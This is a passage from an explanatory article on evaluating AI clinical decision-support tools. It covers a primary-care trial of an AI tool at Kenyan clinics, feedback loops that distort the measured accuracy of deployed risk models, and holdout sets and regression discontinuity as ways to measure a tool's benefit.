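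A trial with a patient outcome as its main measure began days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients, as they report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, having a missed diagnosis or dying. Neither the people who phoned patients nor the family physicians who decided which cases were failures knew which group a patient was in, and the physicians couldn't see the tool's output.

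Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction changed because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. For example, one clinic had 329 patients with the tool and 24 without. The adjustment is sensible, and the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but a result that changes direction when adjusted is weak evidence of benefit.

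The team had optimistically planned for the tool to halve treatment failure. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. Unlike in the earlier study, nobody offered extra incentives to use the tool. Some officers in the control group had probably used it until a few days before the trial and may have kept habits they learned from it, which would make the two groups more alike.

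University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* emphasises the more favourable result, which comes from ratings of 2,000 sets of notes. The odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness were about 70% higher with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues describe blinding for the treatment-failure decisions but not for these ratings. Several measures that reflect care more directly, including correct antibiotic use and new diagnoses of high blood pressure, didn't clearly improve. The tool improved notes, but the evidence that it improved decisions is less convincing.

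Clinicians acted on only part of the advice, so much of its potential benefit was lost. Patient outcomes also had little room to improve, since about 98% of patients had no treatment failure even without the tool. Equally good advice might help more on a hospital ward or crisis line with more preventable harm.

### Why accuracy is harder to measure after launch

When staff act on a prediction, they can change the outcome that researchers use to score it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors see a correct warning and give fluids and a steroid. The patient's blood pressure never drops, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

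Suppose a tool flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of those 100 and 10 of the other 900 would deteriorate. The tool then goes live, and doctors treat everyone it flags.

| | Output hidden | Treatment prevents half | Treatment prevents all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 0% |
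| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 0% |

The tool makes the same predictions in all three columns, but it appears least accurate in the one where it helps most. A manager who looked only at accuracy might switch it off.

This problem affects tools that predict something preventable, such as a suicide attempt, because a good response may prevent it. The Danish trial didn't have this problem. The patient's heart had already stopped when the software raised an alert, so the alert couldn't change the right answer. Issue tags and messages about an overdose are similar, because the text doesn't change when someone responds to it.

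A tool can also stay accurate while doing harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients predicted to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die even sooner, which makes the model's predictions look more accurate.

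Whether a change in AUC is good news therefore depends on how staff treated patients before. For a bad outcome and a tool that directs treatment to high-risk patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that:

| Before launch | AUC falls after launch | AUC rises after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody was treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody was treated | Harm | Benefit |

In the second row, low-risk patients lose their treatment. If the treatment was helping them, more of them now have the bad outcome, which makes them harder to tell apart from high-risk patients. The proof assumes two groups of patients and an all-or-nothing policy before launch, so real hospitals won't match the table exactly. The result is still a good reason not to treat a stable AUC as proof of safety.

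Retraining a risk score on patients whose treatment it influenced can make it less safe. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. If doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, fewer of those women develop the condition. A new model trained on their records would underestimate the danger of their risk factors, and doctors who relied on it might stop giving aspirin to women who need it.

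### Hiding some predictions on purpose

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a *holdout set*, a randomly chosen group of patients who get ordinary care without a risk score. Developers can retrain the model on these patients' outcomes, which show what happens when nobody acts on the tool's predictions. Researchers can also measure the tool's accuracy if it scores these patients but keeps the results hidden, as AI Consult did for clinicians without access.

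Hiding the output for some patients can also measure the tool's benefit. In the sepsis example, 40% of flagged patients deteriorate when the output is hidden, compared with 20% when doctors can see it and treatment prevents half the cases. The 40% is the tool's real positive predictive value, and the 20-point difference is the benefit of showing the flags. The patients whose output is hidden need to be chosen at random. Patients whom doctors saw flagged but decided not to treat can't be used instead, because the doctors probably had reasons to think they were at lower risk.

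People in the hidden group may miss out on help, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that without such a group, everyone eventually gets worse predictions. They also show how to make the group large enough to produce an accurate new model without denying the score to too many people. In their analysis, the total harm from inaccurate predictions and withheld scores grows with the population N as N^(2/3). A population eight times larger therefore has four times the total harm, but half the harm per person. This favours large health systems over small helplines.

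Their argument is strongest for tools that haven't yet been shown to help, including all the tools in these trials, because people whose scores are hidden from staff may lose nothing. The argument is harder to defend when the tool finds an explicit message about an overdose. A crisis line could show staff every such message and randomly hide only scores near the cut-off, where the case for acting is least clear. The trial's findings would then apply only to those borderline cases.

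*Regression discontinuity* compares people just above the cut-off with people just below it, without hiding anything. If the cut-off is 50, someone who scores 51 should be much like someone who scores 49. If only the first gets a call from a supervisor, a sudden difference in outcomes at the cut-off is probably due to the call. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts this method to models that keep changing. The method can't show whether calls help people with much higher scores, and a small service may have too few people near the cut-off.

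Services that can't do either should at least record what staff did after each alert. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that if accuracy falls while staff are following most of the recommendations, the tool may be preventing the events it predicts. That explanation is unlikely if staff are ignoring the recommendations. Fosset and colleagues recommend keeping routine checks of accuracy and patient outcomes separate from studies of cause and effect, and deciding in advance which warning signs should trigger such a study. A crisis line needs this separation too. Cerebral's staff responded faster to crisis messages, but finding out whether this made patients safer would require a comparison group.
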